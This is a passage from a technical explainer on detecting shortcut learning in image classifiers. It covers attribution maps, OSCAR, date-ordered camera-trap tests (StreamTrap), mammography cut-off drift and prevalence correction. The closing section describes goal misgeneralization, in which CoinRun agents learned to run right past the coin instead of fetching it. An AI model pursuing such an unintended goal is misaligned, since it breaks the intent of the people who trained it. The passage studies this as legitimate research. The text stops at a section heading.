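A model may use a cue even if editing that cue alone doesn't change its prediction. For example, if it can recognise a hospital by either its marker or its contrast, it may still recognise the hospital by contrast when only the marker is changed. Developers therefore need to change suspected cues together as well as separately. *HullProbe* does this with ships, dividing each into six parts and testing all 64 combinations of original and replaced parts.

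## Auditing models with attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Editing tests require an auditor to name a cue first, but an auditor can map any image without one, so maps might help to find cues that nobody has thought of. For example, if the highest scores for "deer" lie on a fallen log, the auditor has a new cue to test.

### How software computes a map

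Gradient methods measure how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. The simplest score for pixel *i* is

|∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|,

where *f* is the output for one label and *xᵢ* is the pixel's value. A high score means that making the pixel slightly brighter or darker would noticeably change the output. Software can calculate the scores for all pixels at once, but it needs the model's weights.

These maps tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Integrated Gradients works like the method behind DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps, except that it blends the image with a single baseline, often all black, instead of many reference images. It multiplies each pixel's average gradient by *xᵢ* − *bᵢ*, where *bᵢ* is the pixel's value in the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores 0, even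 if the model relies on that pixel being black.

In occlusion methods, the auditor covers one square of the image with grey, runs the model again, records how far the output falls, and repeats this for each square. Suppose a classifier's score for "deer" is 0.90 on the original picture, 0.85 with the deer covered and 0.30 with the log covered. The log then gets an importance of 0.60 and the deer 0.05. This method needs only the model's predictions, but a 14 × 14 grid takes 196 extra runs per image. It can also miss a cue that appears in many places. If most regions of an X-ray are each enough to identify the hospital, covering one changes the output little.

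To read a map, the auditor lays it over the picture and checks whether the high scores fall on the subject. Adebayo and colleagues describe two ways this could reveal a shortcut: the auditor may recognise the cue among the highlighted regions, or the map may look wrong in some other way when the picture lacks the cue. The auditor also has to map the label that the shortcut affects. If a marker makes a model predict pneumonia, a map for "enlarged heart" may not show the marker.

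### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps on models with planted shortcuts. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or named dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used the spurious score to separate models that relied on a cue (above 0.85) from normal models (below 0.1 for every cue).

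They then used the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look, to compare maps from four gradient methods. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods and three tasks.

| Measure | Maps compared | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | A reliant model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
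| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

A high value is good for known-cue detection but bad for the other two measures, where it means that models that rely on the shortcut produce maps similar to those of normal models.

When a model that relied on the tag received an image containing it, the model's attribution map usually marked the tag. Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for stripes. The maps did much worse on blur. However, an appendix to the paper gives far higher values (0.49 to 0.92) for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and does not explain the difference.

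The maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so an auditor could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the model was using it. On tagged images, the similarity between normal models' maps and the ideal map ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better in normal models (0.76) than in models that relied on it (0.71).

The results for images without the cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but for three of the four methods the tag values were only 0.32 to 0.42, so reliant and normal models did produce different maps. An auditor might still not notice anything wrong, because two normal models with different random starting weights may also produce different maps. Comparing the maps from two such normal models would make the values easier to interpret.

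Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept testing (TCAV), the auditor collects example images of a concept, such as "has a hospital tag", and the software measures how strongly that concept raises the output for a class. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but worked less well for blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores did not distinguish models that relied on a shortcut from normal ones. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a test image with the tag, it ranked tagged training images highly, but an auditor would have to choose a tagged image and then notice what the top results had in common.

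### A study of 200 users

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend using each of several dog-breed models, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible misleading signals, but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions.

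Without the warning, participants gave reliant models a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for concept scores and stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad maps and influential images. SmoothGrad users rated reliant models lower than normal ones, which got a median of 4 with or without the warning. A one-point difference might prompt further tests, but it would not stop a hospital from buying the model.

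### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They first criticised the similarity measures. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, the noise still scored 0.965 on known-cue detection, compared with 1 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the measure evidently depends heavily on how researchers prepare the maps.

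Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a trained classifier. They used images of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal ones. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind a map came from, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

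With Integrated Gradients, the score was 0.72 to 0.83 on a dataset of flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on one of three-dimensional shapes. The classifier beat chance even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Its accuracy on such images was at least 98% for the three-dimensional shapes, although a person would see nothing obvious in the maps.

This is good evidence that training on a shortcut leaves traces in a model's maps. It does not give auditors a way to find an unknown cue, because the classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue. The traces may also reflect something other than reliance on the cue. Cardozo and colleagues built artificial maps that marked exactly what a model used. On images from unrelated classes without the cue, the classifier performed at chance with these maps (0.49) but better with real ones, so it may have detected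 some other effect of the altered training images.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Attribution maps for normal models often highlighted the tag used by Adebayo and colleagues, perhaps because a tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They placed a translucent watermark near the top of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in one training set, half of each in another, and none in a third. The table gives the AUC for telling dogs from cats.

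| Training images | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Test: half of each marked | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each marked | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUC of the models in the top row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so these models had learned the shortcut. The models in the middle row had the same AUC on all three tests, so they had not learned it. If maps reflect what a model has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance in the top-row models.

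Clark and colleagues used five attribution methods to map every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest. The values centred on about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of which images the model was trained on.

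They then calculated R², the share of the variation in these values that each factor explains. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also responded strongly to the watermark.

The results also depended on how brightness was encoded. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with low numbers for bright pixels and high numbers for dark ones. The models did equally well, but two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than before, and Integrated Gradients did so for models trained with watermarks. A likely reason is that, with a baseline of zeros, the factor *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is large for bright pixels in the usual encoding and small for them in the reversed one.

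These results cast doubt on a well-known example of using an attribution map to find a shortcut. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a model to divide its output among the input pixels, to a model that recognised horses. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on horse pictures. Clark and colleagues tested LRP with the same settings. The horse model may well have used the watermark, but their results suggest that the map could have highlighted it even if the model ignored it.

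A highlighted watermark can reflect a real effect on the model, though. Models trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on images with them (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs. Models trained with watermarks on half of each class may also have used the watermark's pixels to correct for it and detect the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues call this suppression, and it helps the model. A cue can therefore have high importance because it disturbs the model, because the model corrects for it, or because the model treats it as evidence for a label. Only the last is a shortcut, and the map does not distinguish between the three.

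The study used one type of network and default settings for each method, so other combinations might do better. The effect of training was small but statistically very clear, so methods that compare many maps from different models might still be useful.

### When the image lacks the cue

An auditor who looks for a shortcut in misclassified images may miss it, because the feature behind the errors can be absent from those images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep, but not to those of cows. The model then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM, a common method that produces a coarse map from the last layers of a network, mainly highlighted the sheep.

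The model made the mistake because the square was missing, and a map can only highlight what is in the image. The same could happen with a deer photographed away from its usual log. The classifier labels it a fox because the log is missing, but the map highlights the deer, so the auditor concludes that the classifier relied on the right part of the image and misidentified the animal.

Bacha and George's method maps the training images instead. It first calculates how similarly a training image and the test image would change the model's weights:

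*S* = cos(∇*L*(test), ∇*L*(training)),

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights. A high *S* means that learning from the training image would also help with the test image. The method then takes the gradient of *S* with respect to the training image's pixels, which shows where in that picture the influence comes from. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square.

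The method was checked on small everyday photographs by keeping only the most influential 20% of a training image's pixels and training on it for one more step. This lowered the error on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08, so the highlighted pixels contained information that mattered for the prediction. However, the method needs the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model rarely has. A red square is also very conspicuous. A stricter test would add the square to images of sheep and cows equally often and check that it loses its importance.

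### Grouping maps by similarity

Inspecting thousands of maps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps and groups similar ones so that a person can examine each group. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a watermark, the two kinds of map should form separate groups. The auditor can find a cue without naming it beforehand, as long as they recognise it in the group.

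In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with few images and a very strong link between cue and label. Most of the repair methods they compared need to know which images contain the cue, so they used SpRAy to identify those images. They found that it performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

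Imbalanced data is a serious problem when auditing for location-bound shortcuts. If 995 of 1,000 deer pictures show the log, only five maps can show how the model treats a deer without it. Those five may not form a separate group, which would leave the auditor nothing to compare with the large group. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistently effective repair in the study, adds edited images to the training data and did not need these group labels.

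### OSCAR, step by step

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the visual inspection with a statistical test called OSCAR, which checks whether a model uses a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, as a shortcut. The test compares three models: the audited model, a balanced model that predicts the same label from data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated, and an attribute model that predicts the attribute itself.

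1. Make an attribution map of every test image with each model.
2. Divide each map into regions, average the importance within each region and rank the regions from most to least important.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images. This gives one list of ranks per model.
4. Calculate how closely the audited model's ranks follow the attribute model's, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranks can explain.
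5. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gives so strong a result.
6. Map how much each region contributed to the result.

The fourth step uses a partial correlation. If *r*ₐₛ is the correlation between the audited and attribute models' ranks, and *r*ₐᵦ and *r*ₛᵦ are their correlations with the balanced model's ranks, then

partial correlation = (*r*ₐₛ − *r*ₐᵦ*r*ₛᵦ) / √[(1 − *r*ₐᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₛᵦ²)].

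Suppose *r*ₐₛ is 0.4, *r*ₐᵦ is 0.8 and *r*ₛᵦ is 0.5. The numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the balanced model fully explains the similarity and there is no sign of a shortcut. If *r*ₐₛ were 0.7 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.58.

The researchers tested OSCAR on models trained on data with a strong link between label and attribute. In the CheXpert X-rays, for example, fluid around the lungs matched the patient's sex in 99.5% of the training images. The partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for these X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for photographs of faces (hair colour and gender) and 0.89 for brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex).

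They then weakened the link in steps. The partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, while accuracy rose for the group on which each model had done worst. Probes showed no such change. In one type of network trained on the X-rays, a probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 when the link was strongest and 0.91 when the data were balanced. OSCAR therefore tracked how much the models used the attribute much better than a probe did.

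The region maps also seemed to distinguish local cues from diffuse ones. The lower part of the face contributed most in face images, while contributions in X-rays were more spread out, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. To check whether the regions mattered, the researchers reduced the weight of the suspect regions inside the network and increased the weight of those that the balanced model used. In one face model, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. In the X-ray models, it changed from 26% to 30% and from 35% to 33%, so the maps helped little there.

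To use OSCAR for location-bound shortcuts, developers would need to record each image's site and have images of every label from every site. The regions must also line up across images, as they roughly do in chest X-rays but not in pictures from different camera traps. The permutation test may also overstate significance, because it shuffles regions separately even though neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance.

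### Several shortcuts in one dataset

An average over all images can hide a cue that appears in only some of them. To avoid this, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, adapted OSCAR to calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. They then make two maps. One shows the regions that link the audited model to the attribute model (shortcut regions), and the other shows the regions that link it to the balanced model (task regions). Software finds eight recurring patterns in these maps, and each image can be a mixture of several.

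To find errors, the researchers calculated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by predicted risk of error. The top 20% of the ranked images contained well over 20% of the errors across the datasets and networks they tested. The method requires correct labels for the first half, but an auditor could then concentrate on a smaller set of images in the second.

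Camelyon17, one of the five datasets, directly tests a location-bound shortcut because its attribute is the medical centre. In the training images of lymph-node tissue, 97% of tumour patches came from one group of centres and 97% of normal patches from the other. The researchers covered 12.5% of each test image and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows results for one type of network, with masks taken from the recurring patterns.

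| Dataset | Attribute | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds pasted onto land or water | Background | +1.3 points | −26.5 points | −8.7 points |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Sex | +0.5 points | −4.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17) | Medical centre | −4.1 points | −6.2 points | −5.9 points |

For birds, the method separated the animal from its surroundings well. Covering the task regions greatly lowered accuracy, but covering the shortcut regions did not lower it. For tissue, covering any of the three kinds of region lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Covering the shortcut regions also widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of label and centre by 9.7 points, although removing a shortcut should have narrowed it.

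Achara and colleagues point out that differences in staining, scanner and colour may be spread over the whole image, which makes them hard to isolate by location. The comparison model may also have been part of the problem. Even when trained on nearly balanced data, it had a gap of 28 points on Camelyon17, compared with 40 for the audited model.

The new maps are also easy to misread. A region counts as a shortcut region if both models rank it higher than expected or if both rank it lower. A bright area may therefore be one that neither model used much.

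### Whether pooling removes the effect of salience

Pooling reduces random noise but cannot remove a bias that all the maps share. Clark and colleagues combined the maps of all watermarked test images and extracted the pattern that explained most of the variation. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for all five methods, whether or not it had predicted the animal in training, so SpRAy would probably find a group of watermark maps even for a model that ignores watermarks.

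OSCAR handles this problem better because it compares models. A bright edge that gets high scores in every model also gets them in the balanced one, so the partial correlation removes much of its effect. The experiment with weaker links supports this. The correlation fell while the test images stayed the same, so conspicuous features of those images cannot explain the fall.

A partial correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is, so it can be high even if the attribute hardly affected any prediction. For example, if the balanced model explains 97% of the variation in the audited model's ranks, the other 3% could still have a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute model. Clark and colleagues' figure of 2% or 3% suggests that the part of a map that depends on learning can be this small. However, OSCAR's main experiments used Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues did not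 test.

A direct test would run OSCAR on two sets of models, using a watermark detector as the attribute model. The partial correlation should be near zero for models trained with the watermark on half the images in each class, and high for models trained with it mainly on dogs. Until someone has shown this, a high correlation is a good reason to edit the suspected cue and count the changed predictions, but not a substitute for doing so.

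### Which shortcuts maps can expose

Attribution maps work best for small, visible marks such as laterality markers or printed text. The auditor has to include images that contain the mark and then test its effect by another method. For example, after their maps highlighted laterality markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between X-rays. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, because normal models' maps can also highlight a hospital tag.

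Maps from any hospital can also expose some cues that work at every hospital, such as chest drains. But a drain often lies close to the collapsed lung, so a coarse map may not distinguish the drain from the lung.

To check whether a model relies on scenery, an auditor can calculate the share of total importance that falls outside a box around the animal. A high share is hard to interpret alone, because the background fills most of the frame and branches and rocks have many sharp edges. It is stronger evidence that the model relies on the background if the share is much lower, on the same pictures, for a comparison model trained on the same species against varied backgrounds. The experiment with pasted birds suggests that such comparisons can work, though it used only two types of background and a camera-trap survey may have hundreds.

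Diffuse cues, such as overall brightness, are the hardest to find. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Models trained on this set had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the label. In four of the five attribution methods, the importance given to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whatever the model had learned. Only Deconvolution gave brightness more importance in altered images specifically for models that had learned the shortcut.

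An attribution map may make a diffuse shortcut look like correct behaviour. If a network identifies the scanner from noise in the lungs, its map could centre on the lungs, just as it would for a network that identifies the disease. Developers will learn more about a model's reliance on contrast, sharpness or noise from the site-only score, from detectors trained on those cues, and from edits that change them across the whole image.

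## Models used at the site where they were trained

Most of the tests so far count reliance on the site as a fault because it causes mistakes when a model is used elsewhere. But some models are used only where they were trained. An ecologist may train a classifier for the cameras in one reserve, and a hospital may adapt a model to its own scanners and patients. At the roe deer's clearing, a classifier that uses both the log and the deer's shape may be right more often than one that uses the shape alone. Brookes and colleagues' chimpanzee models, for example, improved when they also received an empty video from the same camera.

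The advantage lasts only while the site and the label stay linked. A flood can carry the log away, or foxes can replace the deer. A hospital can send its sickest patients to a different scanner. One hospital may also contain several sites, as Mount Sinai did with its wards and emergency department. A held-out-site test doesn't show whether a model will still work after these changes, because it measures performance elsewhere. Developers need to test the model at the same site at a later date.

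### Splitting the images by date

A model that goes into use on 1 January can learn only from earlier images, and it will receive only later ones. A realistic test keeps that order:

1. Sort the site's images by date and divide them into periods, such as months.
2. Train on all the images up to the end of one period, and use only those images to choose settings and cut-offs.
3. Test on the next period.
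4. Add that period to the training data and repeat.

A random split ignores the order in which pictures were taken, so it can hide a failure caused by the seasons. Suppose a camera takes 1,200 pictures in a year, 100 of them in January, the only month with snow. If developers randomly assign 80% of the pictures to training, the model trains on about 80 snowy pictures and is tested on the other 20 or so. A model put into use on 1 January, before any of these pictures were taken, would have trained on none of them. Keeping bursts together does not solve this, because other bursts from the same month still reach the training set. Beery and colleagues' split into odd and even days would also hide a seasonal failure.

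The test should cover more than a year, so that each season serves at least once as the future period on which the model is tested. Even then, the test can't detect reliance on something that hasn't changed yet, so a classifier that depends on the log will pass if the log stays in place throughout.

### StreamTrap

Jeon and colleagues built StreamTrap, a benchmark that applies a date-ordered test to 546 camera traps, each with more than 1,000 images taken over at least six months. It divides each trap's images into periods of 30 days, or longer where a camera took few pictures.

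BioCLIP 2, a large model that can recognise more than 800,000 species, was first tested without further training on any of the traps' images. For each trap, it was given a list of the species that occur there, and it chose the name that best matched the animal. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

The StreamTrap figures average the accuracy for each species, so learning which species is common does not raise a model's score. At a trap with five species, a model that always predicted "deer" would score 20%, however common deer were.

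The researchers then trained BioCLIP 2 further on past images from 20 traps, chosen to range from easy to hard. The table groups these traps by how well the original model did and gives the average of the per-trap results for each group.

| Model | Ten traps where BioCLIP 2 did best | Ten traps where it did worst | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no further training | 85.9% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
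| Ordinary training on past images | 55.2% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| Improved training on past images | 85.9% | 78.5% | 82.2% |
| Improved training on images from all periods | 91.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

Ordinary training made BioCLIP 2 worse at all 20 traps. The improved method beat the original model at 15, but all of the average gain came from the ten traps where the original model had done worst. At a trap where a general model already works well, local training may not be worth the labelling effort.

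The performance in the bottom row is not achievable in practice because it uses images from the future. It is close to what a random split would give, so the 8-point difference between the last two rows roughly shows how much a random split would overstate performance, although part of the difference comes from the larger number of training images.

### Why training on past images did harm

Jeon and colleagues identify two main causes: too few images of the rarer species, and changes in the animals and backgrounds over time.

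To examine the shortage separately, they trained on images from all periods, which removes most of the effect of time. With ordinary training, the model still did worse than the original BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 traps, so change over time can't be the only cause. On average, the two most common species at a trap had about 4,500 images between them and the two least common had 49.

The improved method combines two techniques. One, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, so the model is less likely to lose what it already knows. The other, balanced softmax, changes the calculation of the error during training. If *s* is the model's score for a species and *n* is the number of training images of that species, the software uses

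probability of a species = *n* × e^*s* / (sum of *n* × e^*s* over all species).

Balanced softmax adjusts the model's scores during training using the number of images of each species. At a trap that mostly photographs deer, this adjustment already raises the score for deer, so the model doesn't have to learn to favour them. The software leaves the counts out when the model is in use, which removes most of the trap's species mix from the prediction. In a comparison on 20 traps, using training images from all periods, accuracy was 85.9% with neither technique, 86.0% with LoRA alone, 85.1% with balanced softmax alone and 90.3% with both. Across all 546 traps, combining them raised the number of traps where local training beat the original model from 332 to 474.

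To measure how the mix of species changed, the researchers added up the size of the change in each species' share of the images between consecutive periods. If deer fall from 80% to 50% and foxes rise from 20% to 50%, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Two example traps averaged 0.77 and 0.12. The researchers did not measure background changes this way, but they show pictures of vegetation, light and weather changing.

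StreamTrap therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from a background shortcut. A model could do badly in the next period because it had memorised last month's scenery or because it had been trained on pictures of only five foxes. The light on the animal also matters. At the six traps where the improved method did most harm even with images from all periods, the researchers found large differences between the training and test images, such as mostly day pictures in one set and mostly night pictures in the other. Developers could test the effect of the background alone by pasting the same animals into empty pictures from both periods.

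### Predicting success at a new camera

An ecologist would like to know whether a general model will work at a new camera before labelling any images from it. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any species, averaged over the camera's images. Confidence was moderately correlated with accuracy, but many cameras did not fit the pattern. A shortcut can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

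They also tried to predict whether a locally trained model needed an update after each new period. Updating lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3% when keeping the old model was right, and keeping the old model gave 64.6% instead of 89.6% when updating was right. One method used the model's confidence, and another used the distance between the features of new and earlier images. Each chose correctly only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

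For now, the dependable method is to label a random sample from each period and measure accuracy directly. With 100 separate bursts and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

### When a hospital's images change

A medical model can also fail over time without losing its ability to rank patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial that ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. The researchers had set the system's cut-offs using mammograms from 2016.

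In the first weeks, the system recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it still ranked the women well, but the cut-offs were wrong. After the researchers adjusted them, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. A date-ordered test should therefore report sensitivity and false alarms at the cut-off chosen from past images, as well as the AUC.

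Equipment may explain part of the change. In the study's older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from an older one. Software can matter too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* notes that companies usually design AI products for processed mammograms, because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed data for long. A new processing setting therefore changes the model's input. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a study of breast ultrasound, found that some models performed well after a software update and others generalised poorly.

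Adjusting a cut-off to local data is legitimate, but *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* points out that the adjustment assumes the hospital's past images will remain representative of new ones.

### Stating the prevalence openly

The argument for letting a model use site information is that prevalence is real evidence, just as it is for a doctor who suspects pneumonia on a ward where it is common. This holds as long as people know what prevalence figure the model is using and can change it.

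Suppose pneumonia affects 40% of patients X-rayed on a ward and 5% of those X-rayed in a clinic. One patient from each has the same cloudiness in the lungs, which is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, this finding triples each patient's odds of pneumonia. The ward patient's odds rise from 0.67 to 2, a risk of 67%, and the clinic patient's odds rise from 0.053 to 0.16, a risk of 14%. A well-calibrated model that recognises the department would give these two different risks even though the cloudiness is the same.

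If the developers know each department's prevalence in the training data, they can replace it. Let *r* be the model's risk score, *p* the old prevalence and *q* the new one. Then

new risk = (*q*/*p*)*r* / [(*q*/*p*)*r* + ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))(1 − *r*)].

With *q* set to 20% for both departments, both patients get a risk of 43%, which is correct if only the lungs should affect the estimate. The hospital can also set *q* to the current local prevalence. If the ward's prevalence falls to 10% in summer, its patient's estimated risk becomes 25%, whereas a model that had learned the old prevalence in its weights would still give 67%.

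In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) use this idea to correct a shortcut. They argue that ordinary training calibrates a model to the disease prevalence in each group, which makes it overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Their method fits a separate correction for each group without changing the trained network, using validation images weighted as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

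The correction was tested on collapsed lungs and chest drains, not on hospitals. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. One test followed this pattern, comparing patients who had a collapsed lung and a drain with patients who had neither. The other reversed it, comparing patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on the first test and 0.23 on the reversed test, where it ranked most patients by the drain. After the correction, its AUC was 0.73 on both. With about 25 patients in each group, these AUCs have a margin of error of up to about 0.14, but the rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is much larger.

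The network's features must therefore have contained signs of the collapsed lung that the signal from the drain had masked. But the correction seems to have gone too far with MedImageInsight, a general-purpose medical model. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on the test that followed the pattern and rose from 0.64 to 0.89 on the reversed one.

The formula above changes how scores compare between groups but keeps the order of patients within each group, so it can't improve a model that reads X-rays badly. It also requires knowing each new patient's group. This is easier when groups are defined by scanner or ward, which hospital records usually include, than when they are defined by whether the patient has a drain.

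The current prevalence may be harder to obtain. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports, from 30 medical classification tasks, that software can estimate it accurately without new labels. The simplest such estimate uses the share of patients the model flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

This works only if sensitivity and the false-alarm rate have stayed the same. On the older mammograms, Google's system flagged about 91% of the cancers that screening had found and 6% of other women. At those rates, a recall rate of 12% would imply that 7% of women had cancer. In the London trial, screening found cancer in 0.8%. An automatic update would have treated a change in the images as a large rise in cancer, so hospitals should check the estimate against confirmed diagnoses.

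### The unexpected case

A model that relies on what is usual at a site can miss what is unusual, even if it uses the correct prevalence. Suppose the clearing has one lynx picture for every 1,000 deer pictures, and a certain blurred shape is 100 times more common in lynx pictures than in deer pictures. The odds that the shape is a lynx are 100 to 1,000, a probability of about 9%, so the classifier labels it a deer. This is the best single guess, but it misses the lynx in the other 9% of such pictures, and the ecologist may have installed the camera to find lynx.

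A list of local species is an even stronger assumption, because it gives every unlisted species a probability of zero. At ten StreamTrap cameras, restricting BioCLIP 2 to the species known at each camera raised its score to 82.5%, from 37.8% when it chose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. Regional models such as Fergus's also restrict the choice of species. Neither approach can report a newly arrived species that nobody has added to the list.

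Local training can have a similar effect on rare species on the list. Jeon and colleagues left species with fewer than ten images in a period out of their main test, then added them at the same ten cameras.

| Model | Without the rarest species | With the rarest species |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no further training | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Improved training on past images | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Improved training on images from all periods | 88.3% | 66.8% |

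The model that had learned most about each camera went from best to worst once the rarest species were counted. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common animals and lost some of BioCLIP 2's ability to recognise others. Balanced softmax evidently did not prevent this. Ten cameras are a small sample, but a developer who left the rarest species out of the evaluation would have chosen the wrong model for finding them.

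Updating the prevalence from the classifier's own labels can make the problem permanent. If the classifier labels every lynx as a deer, the lynx count stays at zero however many move in. People need to check a random sample of pictures, including ones with confident and ordinary labels.

They can also lower the cut-off for cases that would be serious to miss. If missing one lynx is as bad as needlessly checking 20 deer pictures, a person should look at any picture with a lynx probability above 1/21, or about 5%. The blurred animal, at 9%, would then get a second look. In the clinic, a cut-off of 10% would catch the patient with a 14% risk, whom a cut-off of 50% would miss. Both rules need a calibrated probability based on a known prevalence. If the model's probabilities reflect an unknown prevalence in its training images, nobody can tell whether 9% means an ambiguous picture or a clear picture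 of an animal that was rare in those images.

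## What these tests imply for detecting misgeneralization in other systems

A system that learns to act can pick up a rule tied to location, just as an image classifier can. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The program that controls the character, called an agent, learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, and training adjusts its weights so that actions leading to a reward become more likely. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin.

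In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. In tests with the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is misgeneralization, in which a system behaves competently in new conditions but follows a different rule from the one intended. The agents were meant to learn "get the coin" but had learned something closer to "go right". Testing them on new levels would not have revealed this if the coin had still been at the end, because the end of the level, like a chest drain in an X-ray, is a cue that also works in new places.

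### Which rule the agent had learned

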